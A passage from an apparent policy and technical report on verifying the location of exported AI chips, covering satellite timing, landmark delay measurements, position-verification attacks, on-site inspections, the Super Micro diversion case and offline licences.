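If the chip already knew the time to within a few milliseconds, it could detect the delay. A relay from Singapore adds at least 8.7 milliseconds to b, the apparent clock error, and an error that large would be evidence that the signals had been relayed.

This figure assumes that the holder forwards the whole signal from an antenna in Singapore. Handling each satellite's signal separately could shorten the delay, so a careful design would have to require signals from satellites in every part of the sky.

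The clock also has to stay accurate between one trustworthy setting and the next. If it runs fast or slow by a constant fraction, the time it takes to drift by 8.7 milliseconds is

8.7 milliseconds ÷ fractional error

A clock error of one part per million uses up the margin in 8,700 seconds, or about 2.4 hours. An error of one part per billion takes about 100 days. The table applies the formula to rounded, typical errors for real clocks.

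| Clock | Typical error | Time to drift 8.7 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quartz crystal | 20 parts per million | 7 minutes |
| Temperature-compensated quartz | 1 part per million | 2.4 hours |
| Oven-heated quartz | 10 parts per billion | 10 days |
| Chip-scale atomic clock | 1 part per billion | 100 days |
| Laboratory caesium clock | 0.001 parts per billion | 275 years |

The clock in an ordinary server is of the first kind. Its firmware could measure a steady error at installation and correct for it, so only later changes would matter. But the speed of a quartz crystal depends on its temperature, which the holder controls. The usual kind of watch crystal runs about 14 parts per million slower at 45°C than at 25°C, a difference of more than a second a day.

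A chip-scale atomic clock is a more serious option. It is about the size of a matchbox, costs a few thousand dollars and draws roughly 0.12 watts. Running it for a two-week sea voyage would take about 40 watt-hours, less than a typical laptop battery holds, whereas the inertial unit in the previous section would need about 5 kilowatt-hours. Its rate drifts as it ages, by up to about one part per billion a month in commercial models. At that drift, the error of a perfectly set clock would grow with the square of the elapsed time and reach 8.7 milliseconds after about 11 weeks. A caesium clock would avoid the problem, but it takes up a shelf in a rack and costs tens of thousands of dollars.

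With satellite signals that have authenticated timing and an atomic clock that the holder couldn't tamper with, a chip could check for weeks that it was still in Singapore without exchanging timed messages with anyone. This is an exception to the idea that a relay can always fool a satellite receiver, though nobody seems to have built such a device for AI chips. The clock would need the same kind of tamper-resistant enclosure as a latitude sensor, and its own battery to keep it running whenever the holder switched the server off.

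The chip could not set this clock from the satellites. If the firmware corrected the clock to match the signals, a relay's delay would be built into the clock, and the comparison would no longer reveal the delay. Even small corrections are risky, because a delay that grows slowly enough looks like ordinary clock drift.

### Why secure time needs a two-way exchange

Narula and Humphreys prove that every one-way method of sending time is vulnerable to delayed signals. In their model, a station sets its clock by a master station. It knows when the master sent a signal, estimates the travel time, and records the arrival on its own clock. If an adversary delays the signal, the station's estimate of its clock error is wrong by the length of the delay. Without a measured round trip or some further assumption, the station can't distinguish a delayed signal from a clock that is wrong by the same amount.

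They also examine several ways to make such an attack harder, such as monitoring the signal's strength or direction, and find that none of them rules it out. For example, receivers can compare their results with one another, but they will not detect an adversary who delays the signal to all of them equally. Comparing results is a particularly weak defence for AI servers, because one holder may control every chip in the building.

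A secure method needs messages in both directions. Narula and Humphreys prove that three further conditions are necessary, and that slightly stricter versions of them are sufficient. Both stations must send signals that nobody can predict, or the adversary could prepare a reply early. The signals must take a path that the adversary can't shorten by more than the error the system can tolerate. The master station must know in advance how long the round trip should take, including delays inside the equipment, and be able to measure it to the same precision.

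Two-way messages alone don't make clock synchronisation secure. The Precision Time Protocol, a common way to synchronise machines on a network, measures the round-trip time but assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. An adversary can therefore shift the clock undetected by delaying messages in only one direction.

Secure time, in Narula and Humphreys' sense, requires knowing the round-trip time in advance. They assume that both stations have known locations, but a chip's location is exactly what the verifier is trying to find out.

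A chip can limit the error in its clock by asking a trusted server for the time. The chip sends a fresh random number, and the server replies with a signed message containing that number and the time, T. The chip measures the round trip as R. The server must have written its reply after the request left the chip and before the reply arrived, so the true time on arrival lies between T and T + R. If the chip sets its clock to T + R/2, the error is at most R/2, whatever the holder did to the messages on the way. The chip must measure R with an oscillator that the holder can't slow down, but an ordinary crystal is accurate enough for such a short interval.

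To keep the clock error below 8.7 milliseconds, the round-trip time R must be less than about 17.3 milliseconds. A message can't travel more than 2,600 km each way in that time, so the exchange also shows that the chip is within 2,600 km of the trusted server. In general, if an exchange is quick enough to set the clock for detecting a relay over a given distance, it also proves that the server is closer than that distance. At the moment of the exchange, the chip therefore hardly needs a satellite receiver to show roughly where it is.

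The satellites and the clock could instead keep the result of a timed exchange valid for longer. If a server in Singapore replied within 2 milliseconds, the chip's clock would start with an error of at most 1 millisecond. An atomic clock with an error of one part per billion would take about 89 days to drift by the remaining 7.7 milliseconds. If the holder moved the chip to Shenzhen during that time and relayed the satellite signals from Singapore, the chip could still detect the delay. After that, it would need another timed exchange.

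IAPS suggests that data centres might use dedicated dishes to time signals to a satellite and back, though it knows of no system that does this. A satellite passing 550 km overhead could get an answer from a chip in just under 4 milliseconds. Relaying the signal to a chip in Shenzhen would add at least 17 milliseconds, unless the holder had extracted the device key and could answer without the relay. Trusted servers at known places on the ground, called landmarks, can run the same test over ordinary network cables.

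## Timing replies from servers at known places

A server on the ground can time a chip's reply over the data centre's existing network connection, whereas timing it from a satellite would need a dish at every data centre. In its 2024 report, IAPS preferred the ground-server method to satellite positioning because the chip's holder can fake a satellite signal but can't make a message travel faster than light.

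The verifier installs or rents a landmark at a place it knows for certain. For the eight accelerators licensed for Singapore, that could be a cloud data centre across town. The test has four steps:

1. The landmark picks a fresh random number (the challenge), sends it to a chip and notes the time, t₀.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives, t₁, and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
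4. The landmark calculates how far away the signer could be.

The messages covered the distance d twice, and they can't have gone faster than some speed v, so

d ≤ v × (t₁ − t₀) / 2

At the speed of light in optical fibre, each millisecond of round-trip time allows the signer to be up to 100 km farther from the server. If a reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signer is within 200 km.

The chip's signing time is part of t₁ − t₀, so it only loosens the limit on the chip's distance. The landmark may subtract at most the shortest time in which such a chip could sign. If it subtracts too much, the chip will look nearer than it is.

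According to a later document from IAPS, most accelerators can't connect to the internet directly, so the server's ordinary processor (the CPU) passes their messages on. The CPU should relay only what the accelerator has signed, and must never hold the accelerator's credentials. Every timed reply needs the accelerator's own signature, because if the accelerator signed once and the CPU answered the later challenges, the test would locate the CPU.

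The owner also has to open the data centre's firewall, which normally blocks unexpected messages. The first landmark then gives the chip's address to other landmarks near the claimed location, and each one times about 20 exchanges and keeps the shortest time. Congestion and detours can only lengthen a trip, so the shortest time gives the tightest valid limit on the chip's distance.

### Choosing the speed

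The result depends on the speed the verifier puts into the formula. Real internet traffic is slower than light in fibre, because cables bend and routers delay messages. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled about 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) cites a typical effective speed of four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum.

The distances between landmarks are known, so landmarks can time one another to measure how far signals travel locally in a given time. IAPS suggests a curve that about 95% of such measurements fall under. This gives much smaller discs, but they are statistical estimates, and a chip with an unusually direct connection may lie outside them.

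Apart from small islands, the nearest part of China to Singapore is the tip of Hainan, about 1,970 km away. The table shows how quickly a chip would have to answer a landmark in Singapore to rule out its being in China.

| Assumed speed | Distance allowed per millisecond of round trip | Slowest reply that rules out China |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 150 km | 13 ms |
| Light in fibre | 100 km | 20 ms |
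| Typical internet traffic | 67 km | 30 ms |

The 13-millisecond limit is the only one based on physics alone. Holders can try to defeat the test by extracting keys, taking over landmarks or using faster private links. Because of those links, the only safe assumption is that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Under that assumption, some chips fail the test even though they are where their holders say they are. IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases, based on its own trials with real ping times.

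Singapore is an easy case because a landmark in the same city should get its answer within a few milliseconds, well inside any of the limits. Gdansk is harder because it is so close to Kaliningrad that the vacuum limit is only 0.67 milliseconds, and a couple of slow routers could add that much delay.

### Overlapping discs

Each landmark's distance limit defines a disc on the map, centred on the landmark. The chip must be where all the discs overlap.

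Suppose there were no landmark in Singapore, but one in Mumbai and one in Perth, each about 3,900 km away. If each got a reply in 45 milliseconds, the speed of light in fibre would place the source of the reply within a disc of 4,500 km radius around each landmark. The Mumbai disc includes Singapore and Shenzhen. The Perth disc includes most of Australia but stops more than 1,000 km short of China. The discs overlap in a lens-shaped area around Singapore, peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra.

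Here, the reply time between the chip and Perth provides nearly all the evidence that the chip is not in China. Parts of China are closer to Mumbai than Singapore is, so timing from Mumbai alone could never rule out China for a chip in Singapore. The useful landmarks are those closer to the permitted place than to the forbidden one.

IAPS worked through a similar case in 2024 using published ping times between cities. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, a one-way message takes 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is not in China. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes most of China, and IAPS recommends an investigation.

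The Tokyo result has less margin than it seems. The nearest part of China to Osaka, at the border with Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km away. If the calculation used the speed of light in a vacuum, the same ping would give a radius of about 1,400 km, which would include Shanghai. The example assumes that Tokyo has no landmark, and adding one there would solve the problem.

Abdou and colleagues use a different geometry to test a claimed location instead of searching for an unknown one. Three verifiers at X, Y and Z surround a client's claimed location, P, and convert the delays between all four points into distances. The areas of XYP, XPZ and PYZ add up to the area of XYZ if P is inside the triangle, and to more if it is outside. A client that delays its replies usually makes the small triangles bigger, and a separate check rejects any client that seems further from a verifier than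 the other verifiers are. In tests on machines in the United States and Canada, the method rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97%) that were more than 200 km from the client's true location. They had in mind an opponent with a laptop or phone hiding behind a proxy, who has far fewer resources than a data centre operator.

All of this assumes that the landmarks are honest and their stated locations are correct. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) has landmarks sign their measurements and combines them so that the result holds even if a share of the landmarks is dishonest. O'Gara and colleagues describe the calculation, which works out for each landmark how far the true location could be from the claimed one in every direction, then combines these limits into a region. IAPS recommends this method for AI chips, citing accuracies of around 100 km in studies that located ordinary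 internet hosts using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

### Tests on rented GPUs

In June 2026, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tried the method on GPUs rented from cloud providers. For one machine that was supposed to be in Sofia, Bulgaria, 30 of 48 servers at known places gave a usable time. The smallest disc had a radius of 3,168 km, from a round trip of about 32 milliseconds.

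The paper reports that reply times were enough to reject 9 of 11 false sites, including Singapore, Mumbai and New York, but its table names only ten false sites and shows one of them, Reykjavik, passing. Reykjavik is about 3,700 km from Sofia. The internet provider's identity pointed to Bulgaria, but that is weaker evidence than the limit on how fast signals can travel.

Using many more landmarks made a large difference. To locate a rented Nvidia B200, the paper used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, 169 of which got a response. One recorded a reply time under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its registered location. Its operator had presumably registered the wrong place. The paper excluded this device because it contradicted all the others. Measurements from the remaining 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out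 all 11 false sites.

The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a disc with a radius of 79 km. That limit is firm if the signal travelled no faster than it does in fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius would be about 118 km. The estimate for a V100, an older Nvidia chip, was within 270 km of its stated site because the nearest landmark's disc had a radius of 298 km. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. The measurements are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

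However, the probes in these tests timed a reply from the host machine's network port, not from a GPU, and the reply carried no GPU signature. The paper argues that a separate fingerprint of the GPU links it to that reply. But a fingerprint snapshot takes about 2.5 seconds, some 3,000 times as long as the fastest reply, and the timed exchanges didn't include one. The tests show that a machine at that address was near the claimed site and that a particular GPU ran the tenant's program, but not that the machine and the GPU were in the same building. The paper recommends the method for cooperative hosts.

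A prototype for Nvidia's H100 comes closer to the full protocol because it uses the chip's ability to prove its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google's commercial Cloud Run service as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary and say Nvidia is developing its own software on the same principle. Renting landmarks would save money, but IAPS advises choosing data centres with direct links to local internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay.

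Groups disagree about how much more testing the method needs. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, cites the H100 prototypes as proof that it works, while technology trade associations want validation at a global scale first. The published tests clearly show that the physics and arithmetic work, but the error rate for thousands of signed replies from ordinary data centres, behind ordinary firewalls, is still unknown.

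### Slow replies and silence

A slow reply proves little about distance. In an example from IAPS, the average round trip from Seoul takes about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and about 349 to Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times further away. A landmark in Seoul could not distinguish the two cities from these times alone.

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, and a signal in fibre takes about 200 milliseconds to travel that far and back. A reply that takes longer than that does not rule out any location.

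A verifier can confirm that a chip is in Singapore, but it can't use the same test to confirm that a chip is in Shenzhen unless it has a landmark server near Shenzhen and the chip's holder lets the reply through promptly. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that the suspiciously large range of possible locations from a delayed reply would itself be a warning sign. O'Gara and colleagues would go further and have regulators assume that a chip is in a forbidden country whenever the measurements can't rule that out.

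That rule is reasonable, but it shifts the burden onto honest owners with poor connections. Reply times between Bratislava and Seoul, for example, are slow through nobody's fault. To avoid false accusations, IAPS would compare measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only if it keeps failing. A record of past replies also helps. If a chip has answered a landmark in 2 milliseconds for a year and starts taking 40, something has changed, though it may only be the data centre's internet provider.

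A missing reply is even harder to interpret. The B200 in the June tests was in the right place and its owner had no apparent reason to hide it, but it didn't answer ordinary pings, and the testers had to find an open port. A chip that doesn't reply might be in a crate or a warehouse, behind a firewall, or on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet for security, and the landmark's measurements can't distinguish these cases.

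### What the landmarks cost

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a few dozen landmark servers at most would cover the world, and that the scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. It allowed $1,500 to $3,000 to install each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. Three dozen servers at the middle of those ranges would cost about $850,000 over five years, which is consistent with the estimated total.

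Later estimates are higher. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Avellar and Grunewald use the same yearly range and add up to $1 million for developing the firmware. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and notes that a network covering only likely smuggling routes could be smaller.

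Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the value of the chips. For a million exported accelerators, $12.5 million a year is $12.50 per chip annually.

The landmarks don't need to be evenly spread. IAPS thought that several each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because they are far from the restricted countries. East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe would need roughly one per major city or subregion. Landmarks inside a restricted country would give better measurements there, but the local authorities could gain access to them. The number needed also depends on how sure the verifier wants to be. In the June tests, locating a device to within 79 km required a landmark close enough to get a reply in under a millisecond, and a few dozen servers can't be that close to every data centre in the world.

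### If the chip does the timing

A chip that enforces a rule on itself might do the timing, by sending a random number to a server at a known place and measuring how long the server's signed reply takes to arrive.

One advantage of this method is that the chip no longer has to prove its identity, so a copy of its device key would not help anyone trying to fool it. Instead, the landmark's signing key must stay secret, and that key can be kept in a building the verifier controls.

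A chip that times replies from landmarks, which are servers at known places, still depends on those servers to work out where it is. Its firmware must contain a list of their public keys and positions, which somebody outside must write and keep up to date. The servers must also really be where the list puts them. A reply's travel time helps locate the chip only if the server's position is known, so a chip cut off from every landmark gets no new evidence of where it is, however good its clock.

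The chip's clock is a weak point if the holder can slow it. A timer running about a quarter slow would measure the shortest possible round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore, 17.3 milliseconds, as 13. Abdou and colleagues avoid methods that rely on the client to measure and report delays, because a dishonest client can report any value. IAPS also suggests having the landmark do the timing if a secure clock on the chip proves too difficult.

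### The key has to stay in the chip

A fast signed reply shows that something holding the device key is near the landmark. The reply locates the chip only if the key exists nowhere but on that chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents place the key on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove.

Chandran and colleagues proved in 2009 that position can't serve as the only credential, so adding landmarks or arranging them better can't make up for a leaked key. The argument is simplest on a straight line, with distances measured in light travel time.

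One verifier is at 0, another is at L, and the device claims to be at p, between them. The verifiers send random numbers x and y, timed so that both reach p at time p. An honest device at p computes f(x, y) and sends the answer to both verifiers. The answer reaches the verifier at 0 at time 2p and the verifier at L at time L.

Now suppose nobody is at p, but one colluder is at a, between 0 and p, and another is at b, between p and L. The number y passes b on its way at time 2p − b. The colluder there copies it and sends the copy on, and it reaches a at time

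(2p − b) + (b − a) = 2p − a

The colluder at a already has x, so they can calculate f(x, y) and send it to the first verifier, where it arrives at 2p − a + a = 2p, exactly when the honest answer would have arrived. The colluder at b does the same for the other verifier, who receives the answer at time L. Both verifiers receive answers at the expected times, although nobody is at p.

The argument holds for any f, so a more complicated calculation doesn't help. In three dimensions the verifiers need more landmarks and the colluders need more people, but the result is the same. The attack works as long as the colluders can calculate f, which a secret device key prevents unless the key leaks.

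The 2009 paper also shows that position can be proved if the verifiers send more random data than the colluders can store, because the colluders then can't copy and share all of it. This seems unlikely to work against a data centre operator, which has enormous storage.

### Quantum messages

Quantum position verification uses messages that the colluders can't copy. In a typical scheme, one verifier sends a single photon and the other sends instructions for measuring it. The device at p receives both at once, measures the photon and reports the result to both verifiers. A colluder who catches the photon early doesn't yet know how to measure it, and can't both keep it and send it on.

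The colluders can still cheat with the attack that Buhrman and colleagues found in 2010, but it needs an enormous amount of entanglement, meaning pairs of particles whose measurement results are linked however far apart they are. Beigi and König reduced this to an exponential amount in 2011, which is still far more than anyone could prepare for a large scheme. Research since then has focused on schemes that are easy to run honestly but require colluders to have a lot of entanglement. In 2022, Bluhm, Christandl and Speelman showed that verifiers could send one quantum particle along with long strings of ordinary data, which are easy to send, and that the entanglement colluders need grows with the length of those strings.

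Experiments are at an early stage. The main practical obstacle is that optical fibre loses about half of the photons every 15 km, and a cheat can pretend that an inconvenient photon was one of those lost. In 2025, a group at Leiden University in the Netherlands used the interference of two single photons to demonstrate the optics for a scheme that tolerates such losses. The group described this work as a step towards a full demonstration.

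Even a perfected scheme would show only where a quantum receiver was, not where the AI chip was. The holder could leave the receiver in Singapore and move the accelerators. Preventing this would require attaching the receiver inseparably to the accelerators, and a device key already does that job if it stays secret.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

A fingerprint can't leak from a chip as a key can, because the chip doesn't store it. Tee and Happel generate a fingerprint by having a GPU's many small processors all try to add one to the same shared counter, over and over. Which processor reaches the counter first varies from chip to chip. The landmark sends a number called a seed, which determines which parts of each processor take part and how long each one waits, so every seed gives a different fingerprint.

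Before selling a chip, the maker would run the test on it with many seeds and record the results. After the sale, a landmark would send one of the seeds, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the record. The high success rate in the trial is more informative than the June tests' fingerprinting result because the trial used 24 chips of the same model, the H200, while the June tests compared two different products.

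This is hard to combine with timing. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light in fibre to go round the world more than 14 times, so the landmark has to subtract a very precise estimate of how long the run should take. A holder who ran the test 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, more than the roughly 26 milliseconds that a straight fibre between Singapore and Shenzhen adds. Tee and Happel recognise the problem and mention overclocking as one way a holder might gain time.

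The verifier also can't check a fingerprint with a formula, as it can a signature. It needs a recorded answer for every seed it uses, and it shouldn't use a seed twice. The trial recorded eight runs for each seed. At that rate, one check a day for five years would take about 1,800 seeds and nearly 12 hours of testing on every chip before sale. The maker would then have to keep the records secret for as long as the chips were in use.

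Nobody has yet shown that a holder can't imitate the race in software, either. Tee and Happel think showing this would take several rounds of attempts to break the method. They suggest developing many different tests, so that a holder who had beaten all the known ones could still fail a new one. For now, a fingerprint is more useful as an occasional identity check than as the reply in a timed exchange. A landmark that needs its answer within 13 milliseconds still has to rely on a signature, and therefore on a key that has never left the chip.

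## Checks at installation and licences that expire

A signed reply within 13 milliseconds shows that a chip is not in China at that moment. An inspector next to the server can establish the same thing and also look around the building. Either result can soon be out of date, because a cargo plane flying at about 900 km/h could carry the server from Singapore to the tip of Hainan, 1,970 km away, in a little over two hours. After that, anyone who relies on the check to rule out China is assuming that nobody has moved the server.

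Some schemes check a chip's location carefully once, at installation, and store the result in the machine. This assumes that the chip will stay there, which is often reasonable because most data centres leave a server in its rack until they replace it.

### A location label in a security chip

*Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built with Intel and other companies. The prototype addresses a cloud computing problem rather than smuggling. Cloud software moves customers' programs between servers automatically, and the law may require a customer to keep its data in one country, so the software needs to check which country a server is in before sending a program there.

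The prototype used three Dell servers, each with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores measurements of the server's software and signs them with its own key. It works like this:

1. A technician from the organisation that runs the servers turns on the security features, which requires physical access, and writes a location label into the TPM's permanent memory.
2. Whenever the server starts, it adds the label to the measurements of its low-level software.
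3. The management software sends the TPM a fresh random number, and the TPM returns a signed summary of the measurements, including the label.
4. The management software checks the signature and compares the label with the value on record from set-up. If they match, the server can receive work.

Bartock and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison as often as every five minutes. They describe the exchange as highly resistant to replay, tampering and masquerading, which is fair, because an outsider can't forge the TPM's signature or reuse an old one. But both values in step 4 come from the technician, and the label is part of the chip's internal state, S, which doesn't change when the server is moved. If someone ships the server to Shenzhen, the TPM will keep signing the word "Singapore", and at that rate the server will pass about 105,000 checks a year, none of which tests where it is.

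The label is accurate only if the server stays where it is or someone rewrites the label after every move. This was acceptable for NIST's purpose, because a cloud company usually wants its own labels to be right and the most likely problem is malicious software or a mistake. Under a rule that restricts chips by country, the organisation that writes the label could be the smuggler. NIST later applied the same approach to containers, a lighter way of packaging programs, and those labels also depend on whoever writes them.

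### Activating a chip on site

A version for exported accelerators would have to take the label out of the holder's hands. Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure, but the parts exist, and they could fit together as follows:

1. The maker ships each chip locked, with firmware that does no useful work until it receives a signed licence. The chip also holds the public key of the issuer, the body that signs licences.
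2. An inspector visits the data centre and confirms where it is, or a landmark does so with a timed exchange.
3. Each chip signs a fresh random number with its device key, which establishes which chips are there.
4. The issuer signs a licence for each of those chips, naming its device identity.
5. Each chip checks its licence and unlocks.

A licence here means a small digital file, not the legal permission to export. An export licence could make activation a condition of sale. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department said that exporting advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require an export licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

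The outside information about location enters at step 2, either as the inspector's knowledge of where the building stands or as the landmark's known position and clock. The issuer's public key enters earlier, in the factory. No outside information enters after step 5, so a chip that unlocked in Singapore will also run in Shenzhen. The licence improves on NIST's label because the holder can't write it and because a chip stolen on the way to Singapore never works. The second improvement closes the gap that Avellar and Grunewald point out in timed exchanges, which can't reach a chip in transit.

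The site check and the signature must be for the same chip. If an inspector confirms the address and the company then emails a list of chips to activate, the company can list any chip, including one that is already in China. A timed exchange avoids this because the fast reply carries the chip's own signature. An inspector has to match the site check to the signature manually and can be fooled while doing so.

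### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Prosecutors say in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

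Prosecutors also allege that the group placed thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical copies, where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. The indictment alleges that before a Commerce Department inspection due in December, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, then attached them to the dummies, while a surveillance camera recorded them. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as a law firm assistant.

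These remain allegations, although Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reported in August that his trial had moved to March 2027, while EconoTimes reported on 1 December that he is due in court on 3 May. Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. It said its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

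If the allegations are true, the scheme did not require attacking a chip. Boxes and stickers are easy to copy, so an audit that only counts boxes and reads stickers does not establish that the chips are there. The alleged scheme would have defeated an activation procedure that relied on serial numbers at step 3, because the inspector would have approved a list of chips that were already in China.

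### Asking a working chip to sign

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet against a list sent in advance, look for signs of tampering on labels, and probe the equipment to see whether it runs. For doubtful cases, they suggest a stronger test that screens serial numbers first and then has a powered-on chip confirm its identity by attestation. A replica has no device key, so it can't produce the signature that attestation requires, even if its labels look genuine.

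This takes more time than reading labels. A server with eight accelerators weighs around 130 kg and can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load, so an inspector can't unpack and start 2,107 of them in a warehouse. But the inspector only needs a sample. If a fraction f of the servers is fake and the inspector tests n at random, the chance of missing every fake is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If every server is fake, testing one is enough to find out. If a tenth are fake, testing 29 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If only one in a hundred is fake, the same chance takes about 300 tests. The inspector has to choose the servers at random on the spot, because otherwise the holder can arrange for only real ones to be tested.

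A relay could also fool an inspector, because a replica could contain a small radio that passes the inspector's random number to the real server in Shenzhen and returns that server's genuine signature. The inspector can make this much harder by opening the case, unplugging every network cable and connecting a laptop directly. The laptop can also detect a relay by timing the reply, provided the inspector knows how long the chip takes to sign to within a few milliseconds.

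The inspector also needs a reliable list of which chips should be at the site. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the Commerce Department's records cover what exporters have shipped over time, not what each site holds now, and that its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only one class of approved data centre has to keep such logs and report on them twice a year.

Auditors could inspect by video instead of travelling to the site. Avellar and Grunewald describe fixed cameras, and also live tours in which staff carry a camera and follow an auditor's unpredictable instructions. They worry about AI-generated footage, and suggest cameras that sign their pictures with a built-in key and stand within view of one another. Like a chip's signature, a camera's signature establishes which device produced it but not where the device was. An auditor watching a tour of a server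 room in Shenzhen would need other evidence to tell that it wasn't in Singapore. A timed exchange with the chips on screen would provide that evidence, but then the timing establishes the location and the video only shows what else is in the room.

### Calling a chip back at short notice

A verifier can also avoid having to work out where a chip is by requiring its owner to send it to a site the verifier controls. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Commerce Department keep a register of chips and their owners, choose serial numbers at random, and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that arrived late, or not at all, would trigger an investigation.

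Returning a diverted chip before the deadline would be difficult but physically possible. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a holder with a cooperative courier could get a chip back within a day. But someone would first have to remove it from a working server in China and get it through two sets of customs without leaving a record. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring a large courier company, such as FedEx or DHL, to make the place of collection harder to disguise. A holder who had diverted many chips would have to return each one without being detected.

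By the same sampling formula, if a company has diverted a tenth of its chips and can't bring any of them back in time, ten requests have a 65% chance of exposing it and 29 have a 95% chance. The number of requests needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so the burden on honest owners is greater when the fleet is small. Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make, citing a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. That is right for a fleet of 100,000, which would have about 450 replacements a year anyway. A company with 1,000 chips replaces four or five, so 29 returns would be more than six times its usual number. The verifier would have to send small companies fewer requests and accept a lower chance of catching them.

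An owner could also bring the embassy a replica, or a different chip with a genuine serial number moved onto it. Avellar and Grunewald would train staff to recognise both. A test bench that could power the chip and check its signature would be more reliable, though every post would need one for each type of chip. They suggest starting in the few countries where they think diversion is most likely. As with an inspection, the result shows only where the chip was that day. The owner gets the chip back and can move it the following week, so the deterrent is the chance of another request.

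### How a chip checks a licence offline

An activation licence with no end date has the same weakness as NIST's label, since it remains valid wherever the chip goes. An end date limits how long a diverted chip can run. Researchers call this offline licensing. Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed it for AI chips in a 2024 report, and CNAS discussed operating licences for chips the same year. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system with a licence, a meter that tracks how much of it the chip has used, and a way to stop or slow the chip when the licence runs out. Their description draws on the RAND report and a design by Petrie.

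In Petrie's design, the file contains a device identity, a licence number and an allowance, followed by the issuer's signature. The chip makes three comparisons before it accepts the file:

1. It checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it keeps in memory that nobody can alter. This prevents forgery.
2. It compares the device identity with its own, so that one licence can't unlock a thousand chips.
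3. It compares the licence number with the last one it accepted, and refuses the file unless the new number is higher. This prevents reuse.

Like the firmware check at startup, these steps need no network, so someone can carry the file into the building on a memory stick. Intel already sells server processors with some functions that customers unlock by buying a licence.

The issuer judges the chip's location before signing the licence, and the chip relies on that judgement until a set date or for a set amount of work. Nothing in the licence file measures location.

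### Measuring the expiry

The allowance can be a length of time. Clock drift hardly matters here, though it matters when a chip uses its clock to detect a relay. An ordinary quartz crystal with an error of 20 parts per million would be wrong by less than three minutes after 90 days. The difficulty is keeping the clock running while the server has no power, which requires a battery. If the holder can stop the clock or set it back, the licence lasts longer than it should. A chip could prevent this by treating a dead battery as an expired licence, but then honest owners would lose the use of their chips when batteries ran out.

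The allowance can instead be an amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues list possible measures, including arithmetic operations, energy used and data moved to and from memory. Petrie favours counting clock cycles, which are easy to track and roughly proportional to the work done. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ cycles in 90 days. The holder can't get more work from the allowance by slowing the clock, because each cycle still does the same amount of work.

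A meter of this kind needs no battery, but the chip has to save the count in permanent memory. If it saved the count once a minute, a holder could cut the power after 59 seconds and the work would not be counted. The firmware can prevent that by deducting each minute's work before doing it. The issuer also must not issue several licences at once, since a holder could save them up and then move the chip. The issuer could ask for a signed meter reading and issue the next licence only when the last one is nearly used up.

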